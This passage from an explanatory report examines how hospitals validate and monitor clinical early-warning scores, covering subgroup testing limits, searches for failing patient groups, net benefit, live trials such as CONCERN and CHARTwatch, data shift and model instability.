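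Gerry and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with an event, and preferably more than 200. Newer guidance moves away from fixed minimums, because whether 100 events is enough depends on the purpose. Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise researchers to calculate the sample size needed to estimate calibration, ranking and net benefit precisely for their particular model and setting. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (2025) extends this approach to models that use a threshold, as ward alarms do.

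These calculations require a guess about how the score will perform. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) shows how to account for the uncertainty in that guess. Researchers can choose how likely the study must be to reach the precision they want, and they can set separate targets for minority subgroups. The required probability matters because a study expected to record 369 events has nearly an even chance of recording fewer. To have a 90% chance of recording at least 369, the hospital in the example would need about 197,000 admissions, even if it knew the base rate exactly.

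Few hospitals could supply that many, but they only need admissions from the group itself. About 9,200 of these would provide the 369 events, and several hospitals could pool them without sharing their other patients' records. The pooled result might still hide poor performance at one hospital. Merging the group with a larger one is riskier, because the results for transplant patients, for example, would again be hidden among those for surgical patients.

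### Proving that every group gains

A hospital considering a subgroup-aware score also needs to know whether it beats a version without group information. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain that any group receives:

benefit = minimum over groups of (error of generic model − error of personalised model)

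The benefit is positive only if every group gains. In the sleep apnoea data described earlier, it was −2.8 percentage points, which was the result for men under 30.

This number is hard to measure in small groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared two models on census data, using half the records for training and the other half for an audit. One group of non-white women gained 1.1 points in the training half but lost 1.2 in the audit half, which included 248 of them.

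The same difficulty would arise on a ward. Suppose 20 patients in a group deteriorate, and a shared score flags 12 of them while a personalised score flags 10. The shared score alone flags three patients, and the personalised score alone flags one. Only these four patients provide evidence about which score is more sensitive. If the scores were equally sensitive, a split at least as uneven as three to one would still happen more than half the time.

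Monteiro Paes and colleagues then asked what any possible test could achieve. The test must decide whether every group gains at least some amount ε or at least one group loses. They proved that, for the least favourable data, its error is at least

1 − √{[(1 + 4ε²)^*m* − 1] ÷ *d*}

where *d* is the number of groups and *m* is the number of people in each. Every extra yes-or-no attribute doubles *d* and halves *m*. With eight billion records, about one for each person on Earth, and a required gain of 1 percentage point, this minimum error is 13% for 18 attributes and 97% for 19. The paper treats anything above 50% as unreliable.

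| Records | Most yes-or-no attributes before the minimum error passes 50% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 4 |
| 1 million | 6 |
| 10 million | 9 |
| 8 billion | 18 |

An error of 97% makes sense only if it is the sum of two error rates, for wrongly approving a model and wrongly rejecting one. A coin toss would then have an error of 100%, not 50% as the paper suggests. The limit of 50% is therefore stricter than that comparison makes it seem, but a test with an error of 97% is still little better than guessing.

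Even eight billion records are too few to reliably test every group defined by nineteen yes-or-no attributes, because there are 524,288 such groups, with about 15,000 people in each. Suppose every group truly gains 1 point and the two models disagree about a quarter of people. The measured gain in each group would typically be off by 0.4 points. But among half a million groups, the largest underestimate would be nearly 2 points, so that group would appear to lose about 1 point, and an auditor could not tell it from a group that the model really harmed.

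The proof assumes that the outcome and the attributes are all yes-or-no, that every combination of attributes forms a group, and that all groups are the same size. Assuming equal sizes makes testing look easier than it is in real hospitals, which have some very small groups. The proof also focuses on the least favourable data, which can make testing look harder than it is. When the team estimated the benefit in partly simulated data, the errors were smaller than the corresponding worst-case limit. An auditor could also do better by assuming that similar groups gain similar amounts, but the verdict would then depend on that assumption.

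Nobody is proposing a ward score with 19 group attributes, so the smaller numbers in the table matter more. Even those are optimistic for deterioration, because they are based on accuracy over all patients. On a ward where 4% of patients deteriorate, a score that never raised an alarm would be 96% accurate. The authors note that their results also apply to missed cases, for which only deteriorating patients count. At that 4% rate, 50,000 admissions would include about 2,000 such patients. By the same formula, this is slightly too few to verify a 1-point gain in sensitivity for even two groups, but enough to verify a 5-point gain for up to eight groups (three attributes).

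The paper also gives a rule of thumb that each group should contain more people than there are groups. This is far too lenient when gains are small. For 50,000 records, the rule would allow seven attributes, whereas the formula allows three.

### Unequal groups and realistic models

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extended the proof to groups of different sizes and to predictions of quantities, such as length of stay. They use the average of the two error rates, so a coin toss scores 50% and their usual limit is 25%. For yes-or-no predictions and equal groups, each group needs at least

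ln[1 + 4 × 2^*k* × (1 − 2*v*)²] ÷ ln(1 + ε²)

people, where *k* is the number of attributes and *v* is the highest acceptable error. With two attributes, a 1-point gain and a limit of 25%, the minimum is about 16,100 people in each of the four groups. Reaching this number does not guarantee a reliable test. It only removes one proof that the test must be unreliable.

The formula in effect assumes that the two models disagree about every patient, but two versions of a ward score would agree about most patients. If they disagreed about 10%, the general form of the theorem would lower the minimum from 16,100 to about 1,600 patients per group. A hospital can measure how often its models disagree before deciding whether a test is worthwhile.

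Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to intensive care records. They compared two models that predicted whether a patient would stay longer than three days, one that used age group and race and one that did not.

| Group | Patients | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | 0.6 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | 0.4 |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.3 |
| Non-white, 18–45 | 696 | −2.2 |
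| Everyone | 13,337 | 0.3 |

The loss in the smallest group is about 15 extra errors. The researchers wanted to verify that every group gained at least 0.2 points, but even the best possible test had an error above 40%. They suggest that a hospital in this position would probably keep the generic model.

When the same team predicted the length of stay itself, every group appeared to gain, and the theorem did not rule out a reliable test. The team concluded that personalisation helped, but that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The smallest gain was 0.0021, just above the required 0.0020, and the decision rule did not allow for sampling error.

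Group information can also change how well a model's explanations work, even when its predictions stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, a model detects pneumonia perfectly from chest X-rays. Adding a white blood cell count leaves the predictions unchanged, but the explanation now attributes them to both inputs, so a doctor can no longer see that the X-ray was enough. Hospitals that display reasons next to a risk score would need to test those reasons separately from the score.

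### Searching for failing groups that nobody named

All these tests require a list of groups, and the list may leave out the patients for whom a score works worst. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed AFISP, a method of searching for such patients. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tried it on a deterioration model they had built to resemble one already used at 19 hospitals.

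The team gave AFISP the model's predictions for 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features that might define a group, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and how the patient was admitted. AFISP first finds the fraction of patients for whom the features predict the largest errors. As that fraction shrinks, AUROC falls, from 0.986 for all patients to 0.919 for the worst 5%. The team chose 0.944 as the lowest acceptable AUROC because a simpler model had achieved it. AUROC for the worst 10% of patients was below that level.

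A second algorithm then looks for simple rules, with up to three features each, that distinguish this worst 10% from everyone else. After statistical checks, 13 rules remained. Five of the groups they describe were:

| Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
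| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Nine of the 13 groups combine two features, so an audit that checked one feature at a time would have missed them. The model's performance in the worst group, patients with both anaemia and lung disease, also seemed fixable. When the team retrained the model with more of these patients, its AUROC rose in that group and in the full evaluation data.

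AFISP misses some failing groups. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search of all 34,716 groups defined by one or two features. The exhaustive search returned 748 failing groups, including all 13 that AFISP found, though many of the 748 were nearly identical. In artificial data with one planted failing group, the exhaustive search found the group 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time. AFISP is faster, which matters when there are hundreds of features or when groups are defined by three or more features.

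Patients with sepsis or respiratory failure are nearly all at high risk, and this similarity alone lowers AUROC. A hospital would have to check calibration and missed cases in these groups before concluding that the model performs poorly for them. The authors also assessed each hospital stay as a whole, but they acknowledge that a real evaluation should look at the alarms themselves, including the groups in which the model fails to alert or alerts too often.

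*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) searches for calibration errors instead. Its "unfairness tree" tests whether the gap between predicted and observed risk varies with each feature. It splits the patients where the gap varies most, then repeats this within each part. The method can also estimate what would have happened without treatment, so that a group's predicted risks don't look too high only because doctors treated the group well.

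They tried the tree on six models that predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in a 1990s trial. The models had similar AUROCs, between 0.78 and 0.82, but the tree found large groups whose risk some of the models estimated poorly. Most of these groups were defined by three or more features. Trees built to find missed cases picked out different groups from trees built to find calibration errors, so a hospital has to decide which kind of failure to search for.

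### Guarding against chance findings

Testing many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) tested 158 groups of intensive care patients. A 5% significance level would flag about eight of them even if none truly differed. After allowing for the number of tests, Adu Bonsu found nine groups with gaps in ranking that clearly exceeded a minimum set in advance.

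AFISP uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction for this purpose. With 158 groups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 158, or about 0.0003, the next smallest below 0.05 ÷ 157, and so on until one misses its threshold. Subbaswamy and colleagues also dropped groups in which the model's errors were only slightly larger than elsewhere, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large group.

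Their p-values still look too small, probably because the team treated 100 resamples of the same patients as 100 independent results, as the FAMEWS software's designers did. All 13 are below 0.0001 after correction, including the one for lung disease without infection, even though that group's interval, 0.90 to 0.95, contains the 0.944 it was supposed to fall below. This objection applies to the marginal groups but not to the worst ones, whose intervals end far below 0.944.

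The team also measured each group's AUROC in the same data they had used to find the group. Such estimates tend to be too pessimistic, because a search picks out groups in which the score happened to do badly. Neher and Wolfson reduced this problem by setting aside 20% of their patients for checking the results. The groups' errors in these patients broadly matched those in the search data, particularly when the researchers ignored groups of fewer than 50. They still describe the estimates as exploratory. A hospital that finds a group in which a score fails this way should confirm the finding in new patients, preferably from another hospital.

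Choosing one main measure in advance also reduces the number of tests. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, prioritizes the rate of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, so a model cannot look safer simply by raising more alarms.

Every safeguard against false findings makes real failures harder to detect. In simulations with 1,000 patients, the unfairness tree wrongly split the data 5% of the time when there were no true errors. But it identified the features responsible for calibration errors in only 6% of trials when the errors were small, and in 92% when they were large. About 40% of the simulated patients would have had the event without treatment, so the tree would need many more patients to detect errors as reliably on a ward with a 4% base rate.

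The Holm–Bonferroni correction makes poor performance in small groups just as hard to detect. Suppose a score catches 60% of deteriorating patients overall, and one of 158 groups has 20 deteriorations. The score would be expected to catch 12 of them, but at the first step of the correction the shortfall would be significant only if it caught 3 or fewer. If it caught 6, the audit would report no significant difference, even though the score had missed 14 patients. For a group that small, the hospital should report the interval and record the score's safety as unknown.

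## Whether better predictions change decisions and outcomes

An accurate score may still not help patients, because staff may already know that those it flags are ill, or may have no treatment that would save them. A hospital can first use past records to estimate whether the alarms would be worth answering, but only a study of the score in live use can show whether patients do better.

### Net benefit

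The usual measure for this purpose is net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true ones after weighting them by their relative cost:

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ *N*) − (false alarms ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *N* is the number of patients scored, and *p* is the lowest risk at which staff would want an alarm. A hospital that sets *p* at 5% will accept 19 false alarms to catch one deteriorating patient. Each false alarm therefore offsets 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or one nineteenth, of a true alarm.

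In the earlier example of 1,000 patients in three risk bands, staff using a 5% threshold respond to the high and medium bands. These contain 30 deteriorating patients and 120 stable ones, so net benefit is 0.030 − 0.120 ÷ 19, or about 0.024. This is the same net benefit as finding 24 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) similarly interprets a net benefit of 0.020 as about 20 more patients per 1,000 correctly identified.

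The score also has to achieve a higher net benefit than two policies that don't use a score. If staff never respond, net benefit is zero. If they respond to all 1,000 patients, they reach 50 who deteriorate and 950 who do not, so net benefit is 0.050 − 0.950 ÷ 19, which is also zero. A decision curve repeats these comparisons over a range of thresholds, because hospitals differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate.

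Net benefit is positive only if PPV is higher than *p*, so it can be positive overall and negative in one group. Suppose the hospital with patient groups A, B and C accepts up to four false alarms for each true one, which sets *p* at 20%. Across all its patients, the score has a net benefit of 0.016. In group B, whose stable patients often have abnormal readings, only 14% of alarms are correct and net benefit is −0.012, so by its own standard the hospital would do better to ignore the score in that group.

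Poor calibration also lowers net benefit. If a score estimates every patient's odds of deterioration at twice their true value, staff who mean to act when the risk reaches 5% will act when it is really about 2.6%.

### Two million hospital admissions in Denmark

In *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint from October 2025, Danish researchers used net benefit to compare NEWS with three alternatives for predicting death within 24 hours. They used records of 2.16 million admissions of 829,610 patients to 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023, across nine specialties. They weighted the records to account for deaths that a score correctly predicted but treatment prevented.

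| Score | What it uses | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 (0.873–0.885) |
| NEWS | The usual measurements | 0.902 (0.898–0.906) |
| DEWS | NEWS-Light plus age and sex | 0.908 (0.904–0.912) |
| XGB-EWS | Vital signs, age, sex, blood tests and medical history | 0.932 (0.929–0.936) |

Like eCARTv5, XGB-EWS is a machine-learned score that uses gradient boosting. It uses medical history by converting the record's text into numbers.

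Including age and sex more than made up for leaving out blood pressure and temperature, at least in ranking patients. As with IEWS, some of that gain probably comes from easy comparisons between old and young patients and from using death as the outcome.

The differences in net benefit were tiny. Across thresholds, the machine-learned score correctly identified at most 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS, and NEWS identified at most 1.7 more than NEWS-Light.

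*The Lancet Digital Health* published a later version of the study in 2026, with 2,080,765 hospital encounters. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, gives these results from it, in correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients:

| Patients | XGB-EWS compared with NEWS | NEWS-Light compared with NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 more | – |
| NEWS 0–4 | 0.9 more | 0.1 fewer |
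| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 more | 60.2 fewer |

The overall gain amounts to about 80 deaths a year across the 15 hospitals, or roughly five per hospital. The Danish researchers point out that staff could not have prevented all of these deaths, so the number of lives saved would be smaller. However, using death within 24 hours as the outcome keeps all the differences small. Net benefit cannot exceed the outcome's base rate, and far fewer patients die within 24 hours than deteriorate in the broader sense that includes transfer to intensive care.

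Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable and use simpler scores for the rest. Under the NEWS2 rules, however, a total of 7 already leads to continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment. Although the figures for high-risk patients look impressive, a better prediction would help these patients only if it changed what happened next, such as which of them the team saw first.

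It would also be hard to decide who should get the simpler score, because staff cannot know that a patient's NEWS is below 5 until they have measured blood pressure and temperature. A patient with a systolic pressure of 88 and a temperature of 34.9°C gets 6 points for those two readings, and NEWS-Light would miss all 6 points.

NEWS-Light is attractive because it saves nurses' time. The preprint estimates the saving at about three minutes per patient encounter and 98.1 full-time posts a year. These figures are consistent only if nurses save three minutes at each round of observations. The hospitals had about 430,000 admissions a year, so saving three minutes per admission would free only about 13 posts.

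### Randomised trials of live alerts

Early-warning scores became standard without strong evidence that they save lives. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials have found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores. It argues that a score is useful only if it gives staff information that is not already obvious and that they can act on.

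In a 2013 trial, accurate alerts reached staff but did not change care. According to the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, Bailey and colleagues tested real-time alerts among 19,116 patients on the general medical wards of one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, and in the intervention group the system sent them to the nurse manager. Flagged patients in that group died or moved to intensive care as often as flagged patients in the control group.

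A trial of a system called CONCERN had a much more encouraging result. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to watch that patient more closely, which affects what they enter in the record and how often. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, explains that the system uses these patterns to predict deterioration. It may therefore help a nurse's concern reach doctors who have not seen the patient.

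The CONCERN trial randomised 74 hospital units in two American healthcare systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays.

The CONCERN trial is stronger evidence than any before-and-after comparison because both sets of units were in the same healthcare systems during the trial, so a general improvement in care would have affected both. But the researchers randomised units, not patients, so the trial is less precise than its 60,000 admissions might suggest. An average unit had about 800 admissions, which would mean about eight deaths without CONCERN and four or five with it. If the comparison group happened to include more units with unusually sick patients, a few such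 units could account for part of that difference.

A 42% drop in the death rate is also surprisingly large for a change in what staff see on a screen. It amounts to 40 deaths per 10,000 patients, about 20 times the largest overall gain in net benefit from replacing NEWS with machine learning in Denmark. The two figures measure different things, since the first covers deaths during the whole stay and the second covers correct predictions of death within a day. Still, the gap suggests that if CONCERN's effect is anywhere near that size, it did more than rank patients slightly better. It may have led staff to act sooner on worries they already had.

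The overall result does not show which patients benefited. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Lee, Cato and colleagues, 2025) examined this question, which is particularly relevant to CONCERN because the system relies on nurses' records. If nurses record less about some patients, perhaps because of a language barrier, the system has less data and could give those patients a falsely low risk.

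Even a trial this large provides little evidence about deaths in a small group. A group making up 5% of admissions would have about 3,000 patients. If CONCERN worked as well for them as for everyone else, there would be about 14 deaths without it and 8 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Before-and-after studies

Most other evidence comes from hospitals that started using a score and compared patient outcomes before and after. Any difference may also reflect other changes over the same period, such as in staffing, treatments and the mix of patients. Many of these studies also overlap with the COVID-19 pandemic.

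*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a machine-learned score used on a general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The ward admits about 4,000 patients a year. Every hour, CHARTwatch uses age, sex, vital signs and blood tests to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. The model first scores each six-hour window and then adjusts for how that score has changed since admission.

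A high-risk result leads to several actions:

- The system pages the patient's doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift.
- Twice a day, the charge nurse receives everyone's risk group by email and tries to give high-risk patients to more experienced nurses.
- The palliative care team receives a daily list of patients newly at high risk and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help.
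- Nurses are expected to measure vital signs every four hours.

Clinicians had asked for no more than two false alerts for each true one. In live use there were about 2.7 false alerts for each true one, even when the researchers counted alerts for patients who moved to palliative care or a closer-monitoring unit as true. The workload was still light, at 2.6 alerts a day among about 84 patients.

Staff responded to the alerts. In the first months, 65% of alerted patients had at least four sets of vital signs taken in the next 24 hours, and about a year later 74% did. This is a lenient test, since taking vital signs every four hours would produce six sets in that time.

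The main outcome study had a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Verma and colleagues studied 13,649 general medicine admissions and, for comparison, 8,470 admissions to specialist medical units that did not have the alerts. If deaths fell by the same amount in both groups, CHARTwatch was probably not the reason. The comparison is less convincing if the pandemic affected the two groups differently, and the general medicine ward took most of the hospital's COVID-19 ward patients.

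A separate evaluation published in 2025 looked at whether CHARTwatch worked equally well for different groups of general medicine patients. It excluded admissions for COVID-19 or influenza and patients already receiving palliative care. The score's sensitivity was similar across groups defined by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood. Its specificity was lowest in the oldest patients, so they had more false alarms.

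In the same evaluation, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after CHARTwatch began. No subgroup had a statistically significant change in these deaths once the researchers adjusted for multiple tests. No subgroup had a significant change in total deaths or transfers to intensive care either. The subgroups may have been too small for the study to detect a change, and the researchers had no reliable data on race or language.

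Counting only deaths outside palliative care can make CHARTwatch appear to prevent more deaths than it does, because the system also refers patients to palliative care. Suppose 21 of 1,000 patients would have died without receiving palliative care, but the alerts led to five of them receiving it before they died. The measured death rate would fall from 2.1% to 1.6% although nobody lived longer. Those five patients may have had a better death, which is a real benefit, but total deaths are a safer measure of whether the system helps patients survive.

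Homeless patients had the largest change of any group. After CHARTwatch began, the share of them with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share did not change significantly among other patients. The alerts may have prompted conversations that doctors had failed to have with homeless patients. The new orders are an improvement if they reflect the patients' wishes, but an audit should check that staff did not limit treatment more readily for homeless patients than for others.

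### Automatic calls to the response team

In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results of a study of Epic's Deterioration Index at 11 of its hospitals in New Jersey. Software recalculates the index every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team directly when a patient reaches the highest risk category. Pennic (2026) gives the threshold as a score of 60. The software suppresses an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

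The study, published in *NEJM AI*, covered 23,132 high-risk patients.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a call to the rapid response team | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Pennic describes this as an 18% reduction in mortality, but when deaths are this common, the risk falls by less than the odds. From a starting risk of 23.1%, 18% lower odds give a risk of about 19.8%, a 14% reduction. The adjusted fall is therefore about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 in the raw figures, so roughly a quarter of the raw improvement seems to reflect differences between the patients.

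Adjustment may not have removed all such differences. The study included only patients whose score had reached the high-risk level. If training led nurses to record observations more often, more moderately ill patients could have reached that level at some point. The death rate among included patients would then fall even if the same number of people died.

The response team's extra visits are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The team saw an additional 12.2% of patients, and the adjusted death rate fell by 3.3 percentage points. To account for that fall alone, the visits would have had to prevent roughly one death for every four additional patients seen. Fewer than one in four high-risk patients had been dying before, so unless the additional patients were much sicker than average, the visits would have had to save nearly all of those who would otherwise have died.

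Earlier calls for patients the team would have seen anyway, staff training, or changes unrelated to the index could explain some of the rest. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Its chief medical information officer, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm."

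This is consistent with the Yale comparison, in which the Epic index ranked patients by risk less accurately than NEWS. If the improvement in New Jersey is real, it accompanied a strong clinical response to a mediocre score.

RWJBarnabas Health did not break its results down by patient group in its announcement. A breakdown would be useful because Byrd and colleagues found that, at a single threshold, the index missed a larger share of deteriorating patients under 60 than of older ones. Automatic calls could therefore send the response team to a smaller share of the younger patients who need it than of the older ones.

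An older study suggests that benefits can differ between groups. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes an American hospital that monitored 6,289 patients on two wards in 2012 and 2013, with pager alerts based on MEWS. Deaths fell on the ward whose patients were older and had several illnesses, but not on the other. Transfers to intensive care also rose on the ward where deaths fell, so patients may have survived because staff moved them sooner. With only two wards, the difference could also have been due to chance or to differences between their staff.

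### Separating the score from the response

In all these studies, hospitals introduced a score together with a way of acting on it. Even without randomising anyone, some study designs can show whether the combination works. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York, in which a computer generated alerts for everyone but sent them to staff for only some patients. Researchers could compare flagged patients whose alerts reached staff with those whose alerts did not. The units were not chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways.

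Researchers can also compare patients just above the alarm threshold with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same risk, so a sharp difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design to evaluate the Epic index on four general medicine units, where an alert led nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The main outcome combined events such as calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care. This design measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients may benefit more or less.

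Neither design isolates the effect of a better score. To do that, hospitals would have to change only the score and keep the response and the number of alarms the same. The Danish trial of nurse-adjusted scores comes close to this, and Nielsen and colleagues found no improvement in survival.

A trial of this kind would be very hard to run if the outcome were death. Suppose a new score led staff to save every additional patient the machine-learned score identified in Denmark, preventing 1.9 deaths per 10,000 patients. With a starting death rate of 0.95%, as in the CONCERN trial, researchers would need about eight million admissions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising whole wards would require even more admissions.

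A trial could more realistically measure how soon staff review deteriorating patients and how many false alarms they answer, as long as it also checks that deaths do not rise. For a subgroup-aware score, researchers could measure both in the patient groups whose predicted risk changes most.

None of the live studies described here compared a subgroup-aware score with a shared one. CHARTwatch and the Epic index both use age, but the studies did not test either against a version without it. No live study tested a latent-class score either. The UCLA researchers ran their six-class model on stored records, so its AUROC and warning times show what information doctors could have had, but not how they would have used it.

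## Keeping a score reliable after installation

A hospital validates a score on the patients, equipment and record-keeping of one period, and all three keep changing afterwards. A new blood test or a redesigned admission form can make the score less accurate even if nobody changes its software.

Subgroup-aware scores have more ways to fail than shared ones. They need extra fields to place each patient in a group, and those fields can be empty or wrong. They also have extra weights, which developers must estimate from fewer patients. A fault that affects only one small group barely changes the hospital's overall figures.

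### Data shift in seven Toronto hospitals

Data shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. *Managing data shifts in clinical AI* describes a 2025 study by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, who used ten years of records from more than 143,000 general medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals to examine an early-warning model. The data shifted significantly among younger patients, among those admitted from nursing homes or acute care, and between academic and community hospitals. The COVID-19 pandemic and a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, also changed the data.

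Only some shifts make predictions worse. When doctors ordered fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) or BNP tests (for heart failure), the model became less accurate for groups such as patients with respiratory or neurological disorders. Moving a model from a community hospital to an academic one could also do harm, according to York University's announcement, although the trade summary gives the opposite direction.

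The team's detector compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. This measure is near zero when both sets of outputs have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. The comparison does not require data on which patients deteriorated, so a hospital can get a warning before any outcomes are available.

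But this method cannot detect a change in how the readings relate to the risk of deterioration. If transplant patients began to deteriorate twice as often with the same readings, the model's outputs would stay the same. The method could also miss a shift in a small group unless the hospital ran the comparison on that group separately.

Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged, especially during the pandemic. Updating every 120 days with data from a recent 60-day window worked best. More frequent updates risked fitting chance patterns or losing older, still useful ones. Training on data from all the hospitals improved overall performance, but some subgroups benefited more than others.

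A score's alarms can also become less reliable because patients are doing better. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied a score that predicts death or hospital admission within 90 days for over five million American veterans in primary care. Among the tenth with the highest scores, PPV fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which added about 18,288 false positives.

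Over the same period, the base rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. This drop would have lowered PPV to about 14.9% even if the score's sensitivity and false alarm rate had not changed. A hospital that sees PPV fall in one group should check that group's base rate before concluding that the model has become less accurate.

### When group information is missing or late

Suppose a woman arrives on a ward on a Saturday and staff leave the field for a previous stem cell transplant empty. The hospital uses a latent-class score with two classes, and its software treats an empty field as "no". At 8 p.m. someone records that she had a transplant, which changes her class weights, based on what the model learned from past patients. Her vital signs have not changed, so the two experts' risk estimates stay at 0.10 and 0.45.

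| | Class weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m., field empty | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.205 |
| 8 p.m., transplant recorded | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.38 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.25, the score raises an alarm at 8 p.m. Staff might think the patient has become much sicker in the past six hours, when the alarm should have gone off at 2 p.m. The opposite mistake, deleting a correct entry, would prevent a justified alarm.

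The jump equals the change in weight (0.5) multiplied by the gap between the experts' estimates (0.35), or 0.175. A missing field therefore changes the score most when the experts' estimates are far apart.

The software would do better to treat the empty field as unknown. If 10% of similar patients have had a transplant, her score at 2 p.m. should be 0.9 × 0.205 + 0.1 × 0.38, or about 0.22. That is still below the threshold, but the software could also calculate the score for each possible answer. Since one answer would raise an alarm and the other would not, it could prompt the nurse to check whether she has had a transplant.

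CHARTwatch, the Toronto score from the previous section, fills in a missing reading with the patient's last measured value, or with an average if there isn't one. It also records how long ago staff took the measurement. This method works better for a pulse than for a group label such as pregnancy, because a patient is either pregnant or not, and an average would fall somewhere in between.

Late entries can also make a score look better in validation than it was in use. Records extracted months later would show the woman's transplant, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the score had flagged her at 2 p.m. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) avoided this error by using only data available at the time of each prediction.

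That study followed four AI systems after deployment in one large healthcare organisation. Worsening performance was more strongly associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the mix of patients. Kopanitsa does not name the systems, so it is unclear how closely they resemble ward scores.

### When a refitted model changes a patient's risk

Retraining can also change a patient's score when nothing about the patient has changed. A model depends on the particular patients in its training data, and a different sample from the same hospital would have produced a somewhat different model. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend measuring this instability with a method called bootstrapping:

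1. Fit the model and record each patient's predicted risk.
2. Draw a random sample of the same size from the same patients, allowing some to appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on this sample, repeating every step of the original development.
4. Use the new model to predict the original patients' risks.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 at least 200 times and measure how much each patient's predictions vary.

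A risk model's predictions can be stable or unstable at four levels: the average risk, the spread of risks, subgroups and individuals. A model can be stable at the first two levels but not at the others. In one simulation with 100 training patients, a person whose true risk was about 50% received estimates from 14% to 85%, depending on which patients were in the training sample.

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023), Riley, Pate and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted the model to a full dataset and to a random subset of 500 patients.

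| | Full dataset | Subset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,830 | 500 |
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Refitted estimates for a patient first given a 20% risk | 15–25% | About 0–80% |

The AUROC did not reveal the problem because it summarises performance across all patients, so individual errors largely cancel out. It mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 across the models refitted to the small dataset.

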